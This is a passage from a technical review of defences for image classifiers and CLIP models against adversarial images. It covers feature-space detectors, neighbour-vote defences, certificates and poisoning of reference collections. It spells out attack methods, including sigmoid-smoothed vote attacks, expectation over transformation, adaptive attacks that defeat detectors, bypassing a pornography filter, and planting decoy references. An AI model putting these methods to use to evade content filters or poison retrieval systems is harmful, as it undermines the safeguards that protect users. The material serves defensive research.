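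Ma and colleagues give a different example, in which two points have the same mean distance to their neighbours and the same estimated density, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36. LID can therefore carry information that those measures do not.

Their detector computes the LID at every layer, using random batches of 100 training images to save time. A logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, then uses these values to decide whether an image is adversarial. It learns from clean, adversarial and noisy images, with the noisy ones included so that it does not mistake harmless noise for an attack. On three datasets and five attacks, the detector generally outperformed earlier ones. None of those attacks was designed to evade it, and Ma and colleagues present the work mainly as a study of adversarial regions. Within months, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality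 for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had built the images on a different network.

### The latent neighbourhood graph

A single number such as LID discards most of the information about how the neighbours are arranged. In *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues keep more of that information by training a network on the whole arrangement. Their reference collection holds clean images and an adversarial version of each.

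The defender retrieves the query's five nearest references, then the five nearest to each of those. These images become the nodes of a graph. The query is linked to every node, and a learned rule uses distance to determine which other pairs of nodes are linked. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each linked node, then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial.

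The adversarial references help. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, they raised the AUC from 85.6% to 91.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

Abusnaina and colleagues also tested several older methods on the same images. They rebuilt one of these, the web-scale search of Dubey and colleagues, as a detector with a much smaller collection and the classifier's last layer as the feature space. The table gives the AUC of each detector. For the last column, the two detectors that learn from attacks were trained only on Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) and then tested on PGD.

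| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, C&W | ImageNet, PGD unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the last layer only | 54.5% | 65.3% | 51.1% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 51.2% | 61.5% | 78.0% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 68.0% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 58.8% | 52.5% |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | 91.4% | 89.7% | 98.4% | 86.1% | 89.6% |

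The graph method did best in a test run by its inventors. LID and the graph method are both trained detectors, and they depend on having been trained on the right attack. In an experiment that left PGD out of training, LID fell from 98.1% to 52.5% on ImageNet, and the graph method fell from 91.4% to 63.1% on CIFAR-10.

Abusnaina and colleagues call their strongest attacker white-box, but this attacker knows only the steps of the method and the training and reference images. The detector's parameters stay secret, so NIST would call the attack grey-box. The attacker adds a term to the loss that moves the query away from the adversarial references in its graph. Against this attack, the detector's AUC was 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 86.5% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was slightly higher than against the same attack without the added term. Extra knowledge should not make an attacker weaker, so the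 term was probably a poor approximation of what the graph network detects. An attacker with all the reference images could instead train a copy of the detector and follow its gradients.

### Influence functions and nearest neighbours

Nearness in feature space is one way to link a prediction to the training data. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, compare it with another, the effect that each training image had on the prediction. For a training image z and a query x, the influence is

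I(z, x) = − ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The formula estimates how the loss on x would change if z counted slightly more in training. z is helpful to the prediction if the loss would fall and harmful if it would rise.

The defender finds the most helpful and most harmful training images, then measures each one's rank among the query's nearest neighbours and its distance from the query. The most helpful training images also tend to be close neighbours when the query is clean, but this match is much weaker when it is adversarial. A logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial images uses these ranks and distances to classify the query as clean or adversarial.

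In their main comparison, Cohen and colleagues ran six attacks, all aimed only at the network, on three datasets. They reported that their test detected adversarial images better than LID, deep k-nearest neighbours and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely clean features spread in each direction. Their test takes a lot of computing time, because every new query requires an influence calculation for each of the training images, which numbered 49,000 in these experiments.

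### The two families side by side

Consistency tests need two columns here, because altered copies and retrieved references place different demands on the attacker.

| | Feature-space defence | Consistency test with altered copies | Consistency test with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender measures | Where the query's activations lie among stored ones | Whether the label or features change when the query changes | Whether the references' labels or predictions agree with the classifier |
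| Adversarial training examples | Needed for LID, the graph and the influence method, but not for deep k-nearest neighbours | Usually not needed | Not needed |
| Access to the classifier's layers | Needed | Needed only if the test compares the classifier's features | Not needed if the retriever is a separate network |
| Cost per query | From milliseconds for a distance to about 1.5 seconds for the graph, and a pass over all training images for influence | One network pass per copy | One feature extraction and one search |
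| What an attacker must control | The query's position at every layer that the defender inspects | The result for most of the altered copies | Which references the query retrieves, or what they contain |

### Feature-space detectors in 2026

Recent work applies these methods to CLIP and similar models. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses LID along with the mean distance to the 10 nearest images in a random clean batch and two related scores. It also proves that adversarial images lie farther from random clean images, on average, than clean images do. The proof assumes that the attacker pushes the features as far as possible from the clean distribution, which an attacker who knows about the detector has no reason to do.

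The experiments confirm how much that assumption matters. With one version of CLIP and the Flickr30k photographs, the distance score had an AUC of 100% against an image attack that didn't take the score into account. When the attacker added the score to the loss, the AUC fell to 61.2%. For LID it fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, so the detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. On another dataset, COCO, LID's AUC for the same model was still 83.8% when the attacker targeted it. The distance score's AUC was between 49.8% and 74.5% in every test of this kind, so Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust is hard to accept for that score.

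The attacker in these tests did not have the defender's reference images, but a different random sample of clean images was enough to find a position that looked normal. This result bears on the hope of Dubey and colleagues that a secret collection protects the defender. Although their defence uses a vote rather than a distance score, both depend on the query's position.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) takes a more direct approach, training a detector to recognise attacks in CLIP's activations. Despite its name, the method does not use votes from references. Three small trained networks score activations from the 4th, 8th and 12th blocks of CLIP, or from the last block alone, and the detector averages their scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the query counts as adversarial only if a fourth classifier, trained separately on the same activations, also classifies it as adversarial.

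Wan and Yang judge detectors by how many attacks they catch at a very low false positive rate, a stricter standard than AUC. Against 40-step PGD at 3/255, VoteAlign detected 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms in 100,000 clean images. An adaptation of GeoDetect's LID detector caught 22.31%, with 96 false alarms, though it had trained on only 256 pairs of clean and attacked images, compared with 8,000 for VoteAlign. TTP, which pads the image and measures how the model's response changes, came second, catching 95.56% with 89 false alarms. Neither type of detector was consistently better in these results, since TTP, which relies on a change of input, came close to VoteAlign and caught far more attacks than the LID detector, both of which use activations.

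VoteAlign adds only 2.62 milliseconds to each classification because it reuses activations that CLIP already computes. In all of these tests, however, the attacker tried to fool only the classifier. Feature-based detection is now very accurate and fast against such an attacker, but the GeoDetect results show that this may be a poor guide to how well it works against an attacker who also tries to fool the detector.

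### Designs that belong to both families

The distinction is less clear for a vote among references, because the defender compares labels but uses a feature space to choose the references. If an attacker gives the query exactly the same features as a teapot photograph in one layer, the query will also have the photograph's distances, LID and retrieved references. A distance check and a vote in that layer will therefore both fail.

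Deep k-nearest neighbours is also partly a feature-space defence and partly a consistency test. It compares an input's activations with stored ones, but a low credibility score often means that the nearest stored activations have one label in the early layers and another in the late layers, which is a form of inconsistency. An attacker whose image matches the teapot only in the last layer may still fail this check.

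BEYOND and the drift tests for CLIP combine the two approaches in the opposite way. They use internal features, but measure how far those features move when the defender alters the image. If an adversarial image has the same features as a photo of a real teapot, their features may still differ after the defender adds the same noise to both, because the attacker matched them only for the unaltered images. To pass a drift test as well, the attacker has to control how the features respond to noise.

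*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) combines feature-space and neighbourhood-consistency signals and measures how much each contributes. Its detector uses CLIP to compare each image with 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and so on. It summarises the similarity scores in 43 numbers, which a small trained network uses to classify the image. Some of the numbers measure distance from typical clean responses, which is a feature-space signal. Others measure how much CLIP's features and responses change after slight shifts, blurring or changes in contrast.

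On CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks that ignored the detector and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 74.1% of attacks using only basic statistics about the prompts. Adding the distance from clean responses raised this to 76.5%, while adding stability raised it to 88.3%. With all the measurements, the detector caught 92.9%. Measuring stability also takes up most of the running time, since the detector has to process three altered copies of each image. It takes 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 13 without the copies and 6 for GeoDetect's distance score.

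Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compared their detector with purely geometric ones, using attacks optimised against each detector. Averaged over three attacks, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 79.3% for their detector's response profiles, 69.2% for neighbour distance and 65.6% for LID. They did not repeat the breakdown by signal under these attacks, so stability may not explain their detector's higher AUC.

### What a separate retriever would add

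A retriever that shares the classifier's features may repeat its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues cite several studies in which a network's output closely matched a nearest-neighbour vote in its own feature space. If the two nearly always agree, the defender learns little by comparing them. This may be why searching in the classifier's last layer did hardly better than guessing in Abusnaina and colleagues' ImageNet tests. But Dubey and colleagues recovered a good deal of accuracy with features from the classifier's own network, using a far larger collection, so a vote that shares the classifier's network can still be useful.

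A separate retriever would help most against an attacker who knows only the classifier. The attack might then leave the retriever's features almost unchanged, so the references would contradict the wrong label. Dubey and colleagues saw some of this effect in their black-box test, where the attacker used a different network from theirs.

The same separation leaves a feature-space defence without evidence, because nothing looks unusual if the attack does not move the features that the defender inspects. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found a partial case with ALBEF, a model that processes images and text separately and then combines them. Their distance score is computed from the output of the image part. On Flickr30k, its AUC was 99.8% against attacks on that part but 54.8% against attacks on the combined output, even though the attacker did not know about the detector. Lu and colleagues' result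 for LID, with images built on another network, fits the same explanation.

Using a separate retriever does not make it robust. An attacker who knows both networks can include both in the loss, and attacks on place-recognition systems show that modern retrievers can be easy to fool. Two separate networks also disagree more often about clean images, which raises the false positive rate. The defender would gain most from a separate retriever that is also robust, such as one trained on attacked images.

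A separate retriever also helps when the defender replaces the classifier. A detector that relies on the old classifier's layers no longer fits the new one. In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved a detector from one network to another and tested it with attacks on both the classifier and the detector. Without adaptation, its average AUC was 29.9%, worse than guessing. A new detector trained for the second network reached 84.0%. The adapted detector reached 87.7%, but it had to run both networks for every query. With a separate retriever, the defender can keep all the stored feature vectors. A collection that stores human labels then needs no change, while one that stores the classifier's predictions, as in the scheme of Dubey and colleagues, needs a new prediction for every image.

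## Attacks that change which references the input retrieves

The query's feature vector determines which references vote, whichever network the retriever uses. An attacker who cannot alter the reference collection can therefore still change the result by moving that vector until most of the retrieved references have the wrong label for the query.

### Why a vote seems hard to attack

PGD needs a loss that changes slightly when a pixel changes slightly, but a vote count changes only in whole votes. Suppose three of a query's five nearest references show golden retrievers and two show teapots. If the attacker moves the query a little, the same five references usually remain nearest and the count stays at three to two. The gradient of the count is therefore zero at almost every point, and it doesn't exist where one reference replaces another and changes the count. This gives PGD no information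 about a third teapot that may be just outside the retrieved set.

The vote changes abruptly, which hinders one method of attack but is little evidence of robustness. An attacker can instead target the distances that determine the vote, because they change smoothly.

Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own deep k-nearest neighbours by picking a guide image from another class, the one with first-layer activations closest to the query's, and altering the query to bring its first-layer activations closer still. They expected this to bring the later layers' activations closer too, so that the query would retrieve the guide image's neighbours. But an attacker only needs most of the retrieved neighbours to have the wrong label, and they don't have to be the neighbours of any particular image.

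### Replacing the cutoff with a sigmoid

Sitawarin and Wagner attack the vote itself. A reference gets a vote if its distance from the query is at most η, the distance of the kth neighbour, and otherwise gets none. They replace this sudden cutoff with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu)),

where u is the reference's distance minus η. The curve is close to 0 for references well inside the cutoff, 0.5 at the cutoff and close to 1 well outside it. The constant α sets the steepness, and they use α = 4. The attacker then looks for the change δ that minimises

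Σᵢ Σ_λ wᵢ · σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(z + δ)‖ − η_λ ).

Here z is the original image, xᵢ is one of the references the attacker has selected, and f_λ gives the activations in layer λ. The weight wᵢ is +1 if the reference has the wrong label the attacker wants, and −1 if it doesn't. Minimising the sum pulls references with that label inside the cutoff and pushes the others out. The sum includes every layer because deep k-nearest neighbours counts neighbours in every layer.

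The sigmoid also concentrates the attacker's effort on references near the cutoff. Bringing a reference 0.1 closer lowers its term by about 0.099 if it starts at the cutoff, but by only 0.009 if it starts a full unit outside. References deep inside the set have almost no effect because they are already counted in the vote.

Sitawarin and Wagner take two shortcuts to save time. They fix η at its average over the training images, which avoids a new search at every step. They also select the references only once, as the 75 target-class images closest to the original in the first layer. All the weights are then +1, so the attack in their experiments pulls wrong references in but doesn't directly push correct ones out. Updating the selection as the query moves might make the attack stronger.

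### Results on handwritten digits

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt deep k-nearest neighbours for MNIST with k = 75 and compared their attack with the guide-image attack. In the table, an "ℓ2 penalty" means the loss penalises large changes but does not cap them. The last two columns are averages over successful attacks, except in the first row.

| Attack | Accuracy | ℓ2 length of δ | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
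| None | 98.83% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Guide image, ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid, ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide image, ℓ2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, ℓ2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Guide image, ℓ2 length held near 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid, ℓ2 length held near 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The attack reduced accuracy to zero, but it had no limit on the size of its changes. Even so, its changes were shorter on average than those of the ℓ∞ attack. The last two rows give the fairest comparison of the two methods because both used changes of nearly the same length.

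Most of the successful images had low credibility, so the defence would often have flagged them. Their neighbours in the first layer generally still had the correct label, which lowers the score. But rejecting everything with a credibility below 0.1 would have cut accuracy on clean digits to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the adversarial images made with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, and 43% of those made with a limit of 0.3. More worrying for the defender, the attack raised average credibility to 0.38 when a larger ℓ2 change was available (last row of the table), although Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed it to raise credibility.

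They also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels. With the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, its accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14%. So the vote was much easier to overturn when it used the network's features, which fits Zhao and Cho's earlier observation that invisible changes do little to disturb a search by pixels.

These results show that an attacker can get a useful gradient from a neighbour vote, but MNIST is a poor guide to how large the change must be for photographs. Its images are small and greyscale, with only ten labels. A limit of 0.2 is about 51/255, far more than the 4/255 or 8/255 usual for photographs. Some of the ℓ2 attacks also changed what the digit looked like. One faded the stroke that distinguishes a six from a five, so a person might hesitate too. Sitawarin and Wagner chose MNIST because earlier research had found other datasets even easier to attack,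 which suggests the weakness is general.

### AdvKNN and ASK

*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network to predict how the neighbours' votes will be divided among the labels, then follows that network's gradients. On MNIST, this reduced the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours to about 6%. In another comparison, the adversarial images had an average credibility of 0.46 with perturbations of ℓ2 length 3.0, compared with 0.10 at 3.5 for Sitawarin and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack. Rejecting every image with credibility below 0.5 would have caught 71% of one set of AdvKNN images, but would also have rejected 48% of clean digits.

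Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, use the nearest references from every class. Their loss grows as the query becomes less similar to the correct class's references and more similar to the others. They tested all three attacks on colour photographs, using adversarially trained networks. With a budget of 8/255, five neighbours and one late layer, the accuracy of the neighbour vote was as follows.

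| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and Wagner | 50.8% | 56.5% |
| AdvKNN | 50.5% | 44.9% |
| ASK | 36.7% | 26.7% |

A defender who had tested only the two older attacks would have overestimated accuracy by at least 13 percentage points on either dataset. The vote may still have helped a little. Under PGD at the same budget, the networks' own labels were right 31.65% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 19.6% on Imagenette, somewhat less often than the vote was under ASK. A better attack on the vote could eliminate that difference.

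Hiding which layer the defender searches gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.2% when the attacker targeted the wrong layer, but it fell to 37.1% when the attacker targeted both candidate layers at once, almost the same as when the attacker knew the right layer.

The vote margin before the attack predicted which images would resist. Wang and colleagues found that the 50 nearest references voted unanimously for 86.89% of the images that resisted, compared with 22.91% of those that the attack changed. A large margin on the clean image therefore helps, as the worked examples suggested, but the defender cannot rely on a large margin in a submitted query because an attack may have produced it.

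Wang and colleagues also trained networks to resist their own attack, which raised the vote's accuracy under that attack from 36.7% to 43.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.7% to 30.6% on Imagenette.

### Attacking without the reference collection

All of these attackers had access to the training images that the defender searched. Dubey and colleagues hoped that keeping the collection secret would protect the defender, but they did not test an attack that does not use the collection.

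*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* contains such a test, in its experiment on filtering pornographic images. The filter gives each query the label of its nearest reference among 1,500 pictures, which are safe, unsafe or in between. The attacker knows the feature extractor but has none of those pictures. Instead, the attacker collects 16 other safe pictures and changes the unsafe query to bring its feature vector closer to theirs, minimising

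Σ ‖g(x + δ) − g(y)‖²

over the 16 pictures y, with all feature vectors scaled to length one. With an ordinary CLIP model as the extractor and a budget of 8/255, the share of unsafe pictures that the filter recognised fell from 91.6% to 4.2%.

Keeping the collection secret offered almost no protection here, because the defender's safe pictures lie in roughly the same region of feature space as the attacker's. The attacker only needs to move the query into that region. If the query moved far enough into it, most of the neighbours in a 50-neighbour vote would also be safe pictures.

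### Attacking the average over alterations

A defender who tests the query with random noise or crops adds a second obstacle. The attacker cannot know which random copies the defender will use, and a δ fitted to one set of copies may fail on the next. The standard answer is to attack the average over all of them, a method called expectation over transformation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the formula behind it. If T is a random alteration and L is the attacker's loss,

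∇ E[ L(T(x)) ] = E[ ∇L(T(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(Tⱼ(x)).

The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from a sample. At each step of PGD, the attacker

1. draws n random alterations of the kind the defender uses;
2. applies each to the current image and computes the gradient of the loss for that copy;
3. averages the n gradients and takes one step in that direction;
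4. draws new alterations and repeats.

Over many steps, the parts of δ that work only for particular copies tend to cancel out, while those that work for most copies build up. The attack takes about n times as much computation as ordinary PGD. Some alterations, such as rounding pixel values, have no useful gradient. For these, the attacker can apply the alteration when computing the output but treat it as if it had changed nothing when computing the gradient.

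This method combines easily with the sigmoid. Against a defender who retrieves references for every altered copy, the attacker could minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢ · σ( ‖g(xᵢ) − g(Tⱼ(x + δ))‖ − η ),

with an extra term to keep the classifier's own label wrong. Every part of this objective has a usable gradient. Since no published system seems to run the full test, there is no measurement of how large a δ this attack would need.

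### A detector that also rejects images for being too stable

The adversarial image deep among the teapots in the earlier worked example passed because slight alterations could not change its label. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, designed a detector for this case. It checks whether an image has two properties of natural photographs. Random noise rarely changes a natural photograph's label, but a carefully chosen small change nearly always can. The photograph is therefore stable in almost every direction but close to a boundary in a few.

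- It adds Gaussian noise to the query and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. A large change is suspicious.
- It attacks the query itself and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label, once towards a chosen label and once towards any other label. A large number of steps is suspicious.

An image just across a boundary should fail the noise test, and if an attacker pushes it far enough past the boundary to withstand noise, it should need too many steps to change class.

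Yu and colleagues first showed that the noise test fails when used alone. They added the average effect of noise to the attacker's loss, estimating it from random samples as in the procedure above. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images were roughly as stable as natural ones, and with more steps they became more stable. The same attack is the obvious one to try against the strong-noise gate that Malik and colleagues built for CLIP. The comparison isn't exact, because Yu and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 (about 25/255) and measured probabilities rather than features.

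They then attacked the whole detector. To defeat the step count, they added terms that favour images whose label would change after a single gradient step. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet under PGD, with each detector set to reject 20% of clean images. The step size here is the learning rate of the attacker's optimiser.

| Attacker's step size | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen label, alone | Full detector |
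|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The attacks that evaded one test tended to fail the other, and Yu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot pass both. But natural photographs of teapots are labelled "teapot" and pass both tests. The detector works only if no such image lies within the attacker's budget around the photograph of the dog, and failing to find one does not prove that there is none. Even with the reported results, the detector would be hard to use in practice, because it misses half the attacks, rejects a fifth of clean images and takes about five seconds of computing per clean image.

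A year later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated this detector and 12 other defences. The developers had claimed that all 13 could withstand a white-box attacker, and had tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the tools for stronger attacks already existed, but the developers had used them badly in their evaluations.

Four of their general recommendations apply to their attack on Yu and colleagues' detector. The attacker should target something close to the complete defence, concentrate on the components that matter most, choose the goal that is easiest to optimise, and use a loss that is higher only when the attack is stronger. The prediction attack of Dubey and colleagues does not follow the last recommendation, because part of its loss has no effect on the vote.

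For detectors in general, Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing a natural image from another class and altering the input to match its activations in an inner layer. A dog image altered to match a teapot photograph, for example, then behaves much like that photograph in later layers, and may be similarly close to decision boundaries. This resembles Papernot and McDaniel's guide-image attack, which did poorly against deep k-nearest neighbours but may work better against the many detectors that don't check every layer.

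Tramèr and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked against all 13 defences. Coding agents can now do much of the work of writing and adjusting an attack, so this conclusion may be out of date.

### What a strong detection claim implies

Tramèr's reduction, introduced at the start, can help show which claims deserve suspicion before anyone has built the right attack. It turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a very slow classifier that is robust at ε/2. The same result holds in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

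Tramèr gives reasons to doubt that slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, but knows of no proof that they can't be. If they can, the reduction shows little. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images, which seems to require more data rather than more computation. The classifier in the reduction needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only when it answers a query. So if the claim about the detector is true, there is a way to get much more robustness from the same data.

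The check subtracts the detector's false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives a lower bound on the accuracy that the claim implies. For the LID detector of Ma and colleagues, the reported results on MNIST imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy against changes of ℓ2 length 2.1. The best classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had 72% accuracy against such changes.

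Wan and Yang's VoteAlign missed 0.03% of successful attacks at 3/255 and rejected about 0.03% of clean images, but these figures apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. If they held for every possible attack, the same arithmetic would imply a classifier that keeps almost all of CLIP's accuracy at 1.5/255, whereas Xing and colleagues found that PGD at only 1/255 reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 2.70%.

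Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Yu and colleagues' results imply an accuracy of at least 7% at half the attacker's budget, compared with 5% for the best classifier, so their claim looked only slightly too good. The results for Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector implied 66%, compared with 79% for the best classifier, so they raised no suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues defeated both detectors.

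For defences with proofs, the relationship is close to what the reduction predicts. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The reduction applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches when their size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed.

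A detector that consults a billion photographs should be compared with classifiers trained on similarly large datasets, because the reference collection is part of the data that the resulting classifier would use. High robustness would be less surprising from such a detector than from one with only the CIFAR-10 training set, although no retrieval system described so far has shown such robustness against a well-informed attacker.

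### A certificate for the nearest reference

A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. Wu and colleagues provide one for a single retrieved reference with RetrievalGuard, the system described earlier that averages the features of noisy copies. Let d be the distance from the query's averaged vector to the nearest reference with a wrong label, minus the distance to the nearest with the right label. If d is positive, the nearest reference keeps the right label under any change with an ℓ2 length below

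r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹( 1/2 + d / (8F) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and F is the greatest possible length of a feature vector, here 1.

The proof assumes Gaussian noise and an unchanged reference collection. Its only assumption about the feature extractor is the limit on vector length. In use, the defender doesn't know a query's true label but can use the label of the nearest reference instead. The certificate then applies to that label, whether or not it is correct.

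The defender must also allow for error, because a finite number of copies gives only an estimate of the average. At 99% confidence and with 128 numbers per vector, Wu and colleagues' formula subtracts about 0.07 from d for 100,000 copies and about 0.22 for 10,000. A query gets no certificate if its d is smaller than the amount subtracted. In their experiments with product photographs, this rule excluded about 4% of correctly retrieved images with 100,000 copies and 14% with 10,000.

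Suppose σ = 1 and d is measured at 0.40 with 100,000 copies. The correction lowers d to 0.33, which gives a certified radius of 0.21. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, moves each value by about a seventh of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move each value almost 30 times as far.

With stronger noise, the certificate covers larger changes, but fewer images retrieve a correct reference in the first place. Training the feature extractor on noisy images improved the results at every noise level that Wu and colleagues tried, and longer feature vectors also helped.

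They leave larger neighbourhoods to future work. The vote-margin condition given earlier suggests how to extend the result, but the extended result would have the same small radius, because an attacker could move the averaged vector just as far as before.

### Encoders that keep sensible neighbours

Adversarial training of the retriever gives no proof of robustness, but it has worked against much larger changes. The 2025 paper on robust CLIP models tested FARE training on searches for photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. The attacker had no access to the reference pictures and moved the query's features as far as possible from their original position, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Search quality fell almost to zero with ordinary CLIP and with DreamSim. The FARE-trained model kept much more of its quality and lost only a little on clean queries. This agrees with the example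 searches described earlier, in which the neighbours it retrieved still had the right content.

The FARE-trained version of the pornography filter still recognised 75.0% of attacked unsafe pictures. It was less robust when the attacker tried to make safe pictures look unsafe, labelling only 50.6% of them correctly, down from 88.6% without an attack.

These figures are more credible than most in this area, but they are still upper limits. The researchers checked for gradient masking on the related task of judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Accuracy fell to zero with a large enough budget, running the attack for longer made little difference, and Square Attack did no better than the gradient attack. But in the test of the filter, the attacker aimed at the average of 16 pictures of their own. An attacker with a copy of the reference collection could aim each query at the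 safe reference that is easiest to reach, which might lower the 75.0% further.

The researchers also combined the robust filter with the one used to clean LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions. The LAION-5B filter is a small classifier on top of ordinary CLIP features. It recognised 99.6% of unsafe pictures without an attack, 28.2% after an attack on its CLIP features, and none when the attacker knew the whole filter. Rejecting a picture if either filter found it unsafe raised detection under the CLIP-feature attack to 91.0%. But an attacker trying to get safe pictures blocked then had to fool only one of the two filters, and just 9.3% of attacked safe pictures got through.

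## Attacks that alter the reference images

The RetrievalGuard certificate assumes that the reference collection is unaltered. An attacker with write access to the collection can leave the query unchanged and alter the reference images it is compared with.

### Who can write to the collection

The severity of this threat depends on where the reference images come from. If the collection is curated, nobody outside the organisation can add images to it, so an outsider would have to break into the store or tamper with an image before the curators copied it.

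Many useful collections are open to contributors. On a marketplace or a social network, anyone with an account can upload a picture and usually write its title or tags. Scraped collections are even more open, because the defender copies whatever is on public pages and the attacker only has to publish something there. Dubey and colleagues got their best results with a collection of a billion social media pictures chosen by hashtag, so ordinary users had supplied both the pictures and the hashtags. A defender can freeze such a collection to keep out later posts, but the references then go out of date.

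Suppose 50 reference images vote on the label of a photograph of a golden retriever, 38 for "golden retriever" and 12 for "teapot". An attacker with write access to the reference images could do any of the following.

- Relabel one of the 38 as "teapot". The count becomes 37 to 13.
- Add a picture labelled "teapot" close to the query. It pushes out the 50th reference, and if that was a golden retriever, the count is again 37 to 13.
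- Alter a stored golden retriever so that its features move away, or delete it. The 51st reference takes its place, and the count becomes 37 to 13 if that one is a teapot.

Each change removes at most one vote from the leader and adds at most one to the runner-up. Outsiders can rarely edit other people's uploads, so adding pictures is the realistic option for them.

If contributors supply the labels, the attacker can simply upload ordinary photographs of dogs labelled "teapot", with no need for adversarial images. In the scheme of Dubey and colleagues, the votes are the classifier's own predictions, so the attacker has to upload a picture that the retriever places among the dogs and the classifier labels "teapot". That is probably hard if both rely on late layers of the same network, because the prediction then follows closely from the features. A separate retriever helps against altered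 queries, but it may make this kind of poisoning easier, because the attacker could take a real photograph of a teapot and alter it until the retriever places it among the dogs.

### Decoys in a face-search database

In the most direct study of planted references, *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) wanted to protect people from companies that scrape named photographs and sell face searches. A customer submits a photograph of a stranger, and the company returns the names attached to the nearest stored faces. The people in the database can't control the query or withdraw pictures the company already has, but they can influence what it scrapes next.

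Volunteers post photographs of themselves, altered so that the face network gives them the features of the person they want to protect. Each volunteer uses PGD to solve

minimise D( f(x + δ), v ) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is the volunteer's photograph, f is the face network, v is a target point among the protected person's feature vectors, and D is the squared distance between vectors scaled to length one. A search for the protected person should then return mostly decoys, with the volunteers' names.

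Every decoy is correctly labelled with the name of the volunteer it shows, so a person checking the database would find nothing wrong with it.

The main tests used 19 people with 50 clean photographs each, and the results depended heavily on the choice of target point. When the volunteers aimed all their decoys at the same photograph of the protected person, the nearest result was still that person 80% to 90% of the time. When they aimed each decoy at a randomly chosen photograph of the person, that figure fell to about 20%. Decoys aimed at the average of the person's feature vectors were less often the nearest result, but the protected person's share of the results fell as the search returned more pictures. An attacker facing a vote among 50 references would therefore probably aim at the average.

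Evtimov and colleagues estimate that volunteers who have the face network need two to four decoys for every clean photograph, but elsewhere in the paper they say it takes at least five to bring the share of correct first results below 50%. To attack Microsoft's Azure face service, whose network they could not inspect, they built the decoys using two public networks and allowed changes about 12 times as large. With 36 decoys per clean photograph, or 1,800 for someone with 50 photographs in the database, the service recognised the protected person less than 10% of the time.

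These results concern the nearest face, or the mix of faces returned, not a vote. The scheme also spreads the decoys over many names so the search doesn't point to one innocent volunteer. Someone attacking a vote would instead give every planted picture the same label.

### One picture that many queries retrieve

A decoy targets one person, but an attacker can also build an image that turns up in thousands of unrelated searches. Large collections of feature vectors naturally contain a few hubs, items that are unusually close to many others without resembling them. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) create such hubs deliberately.

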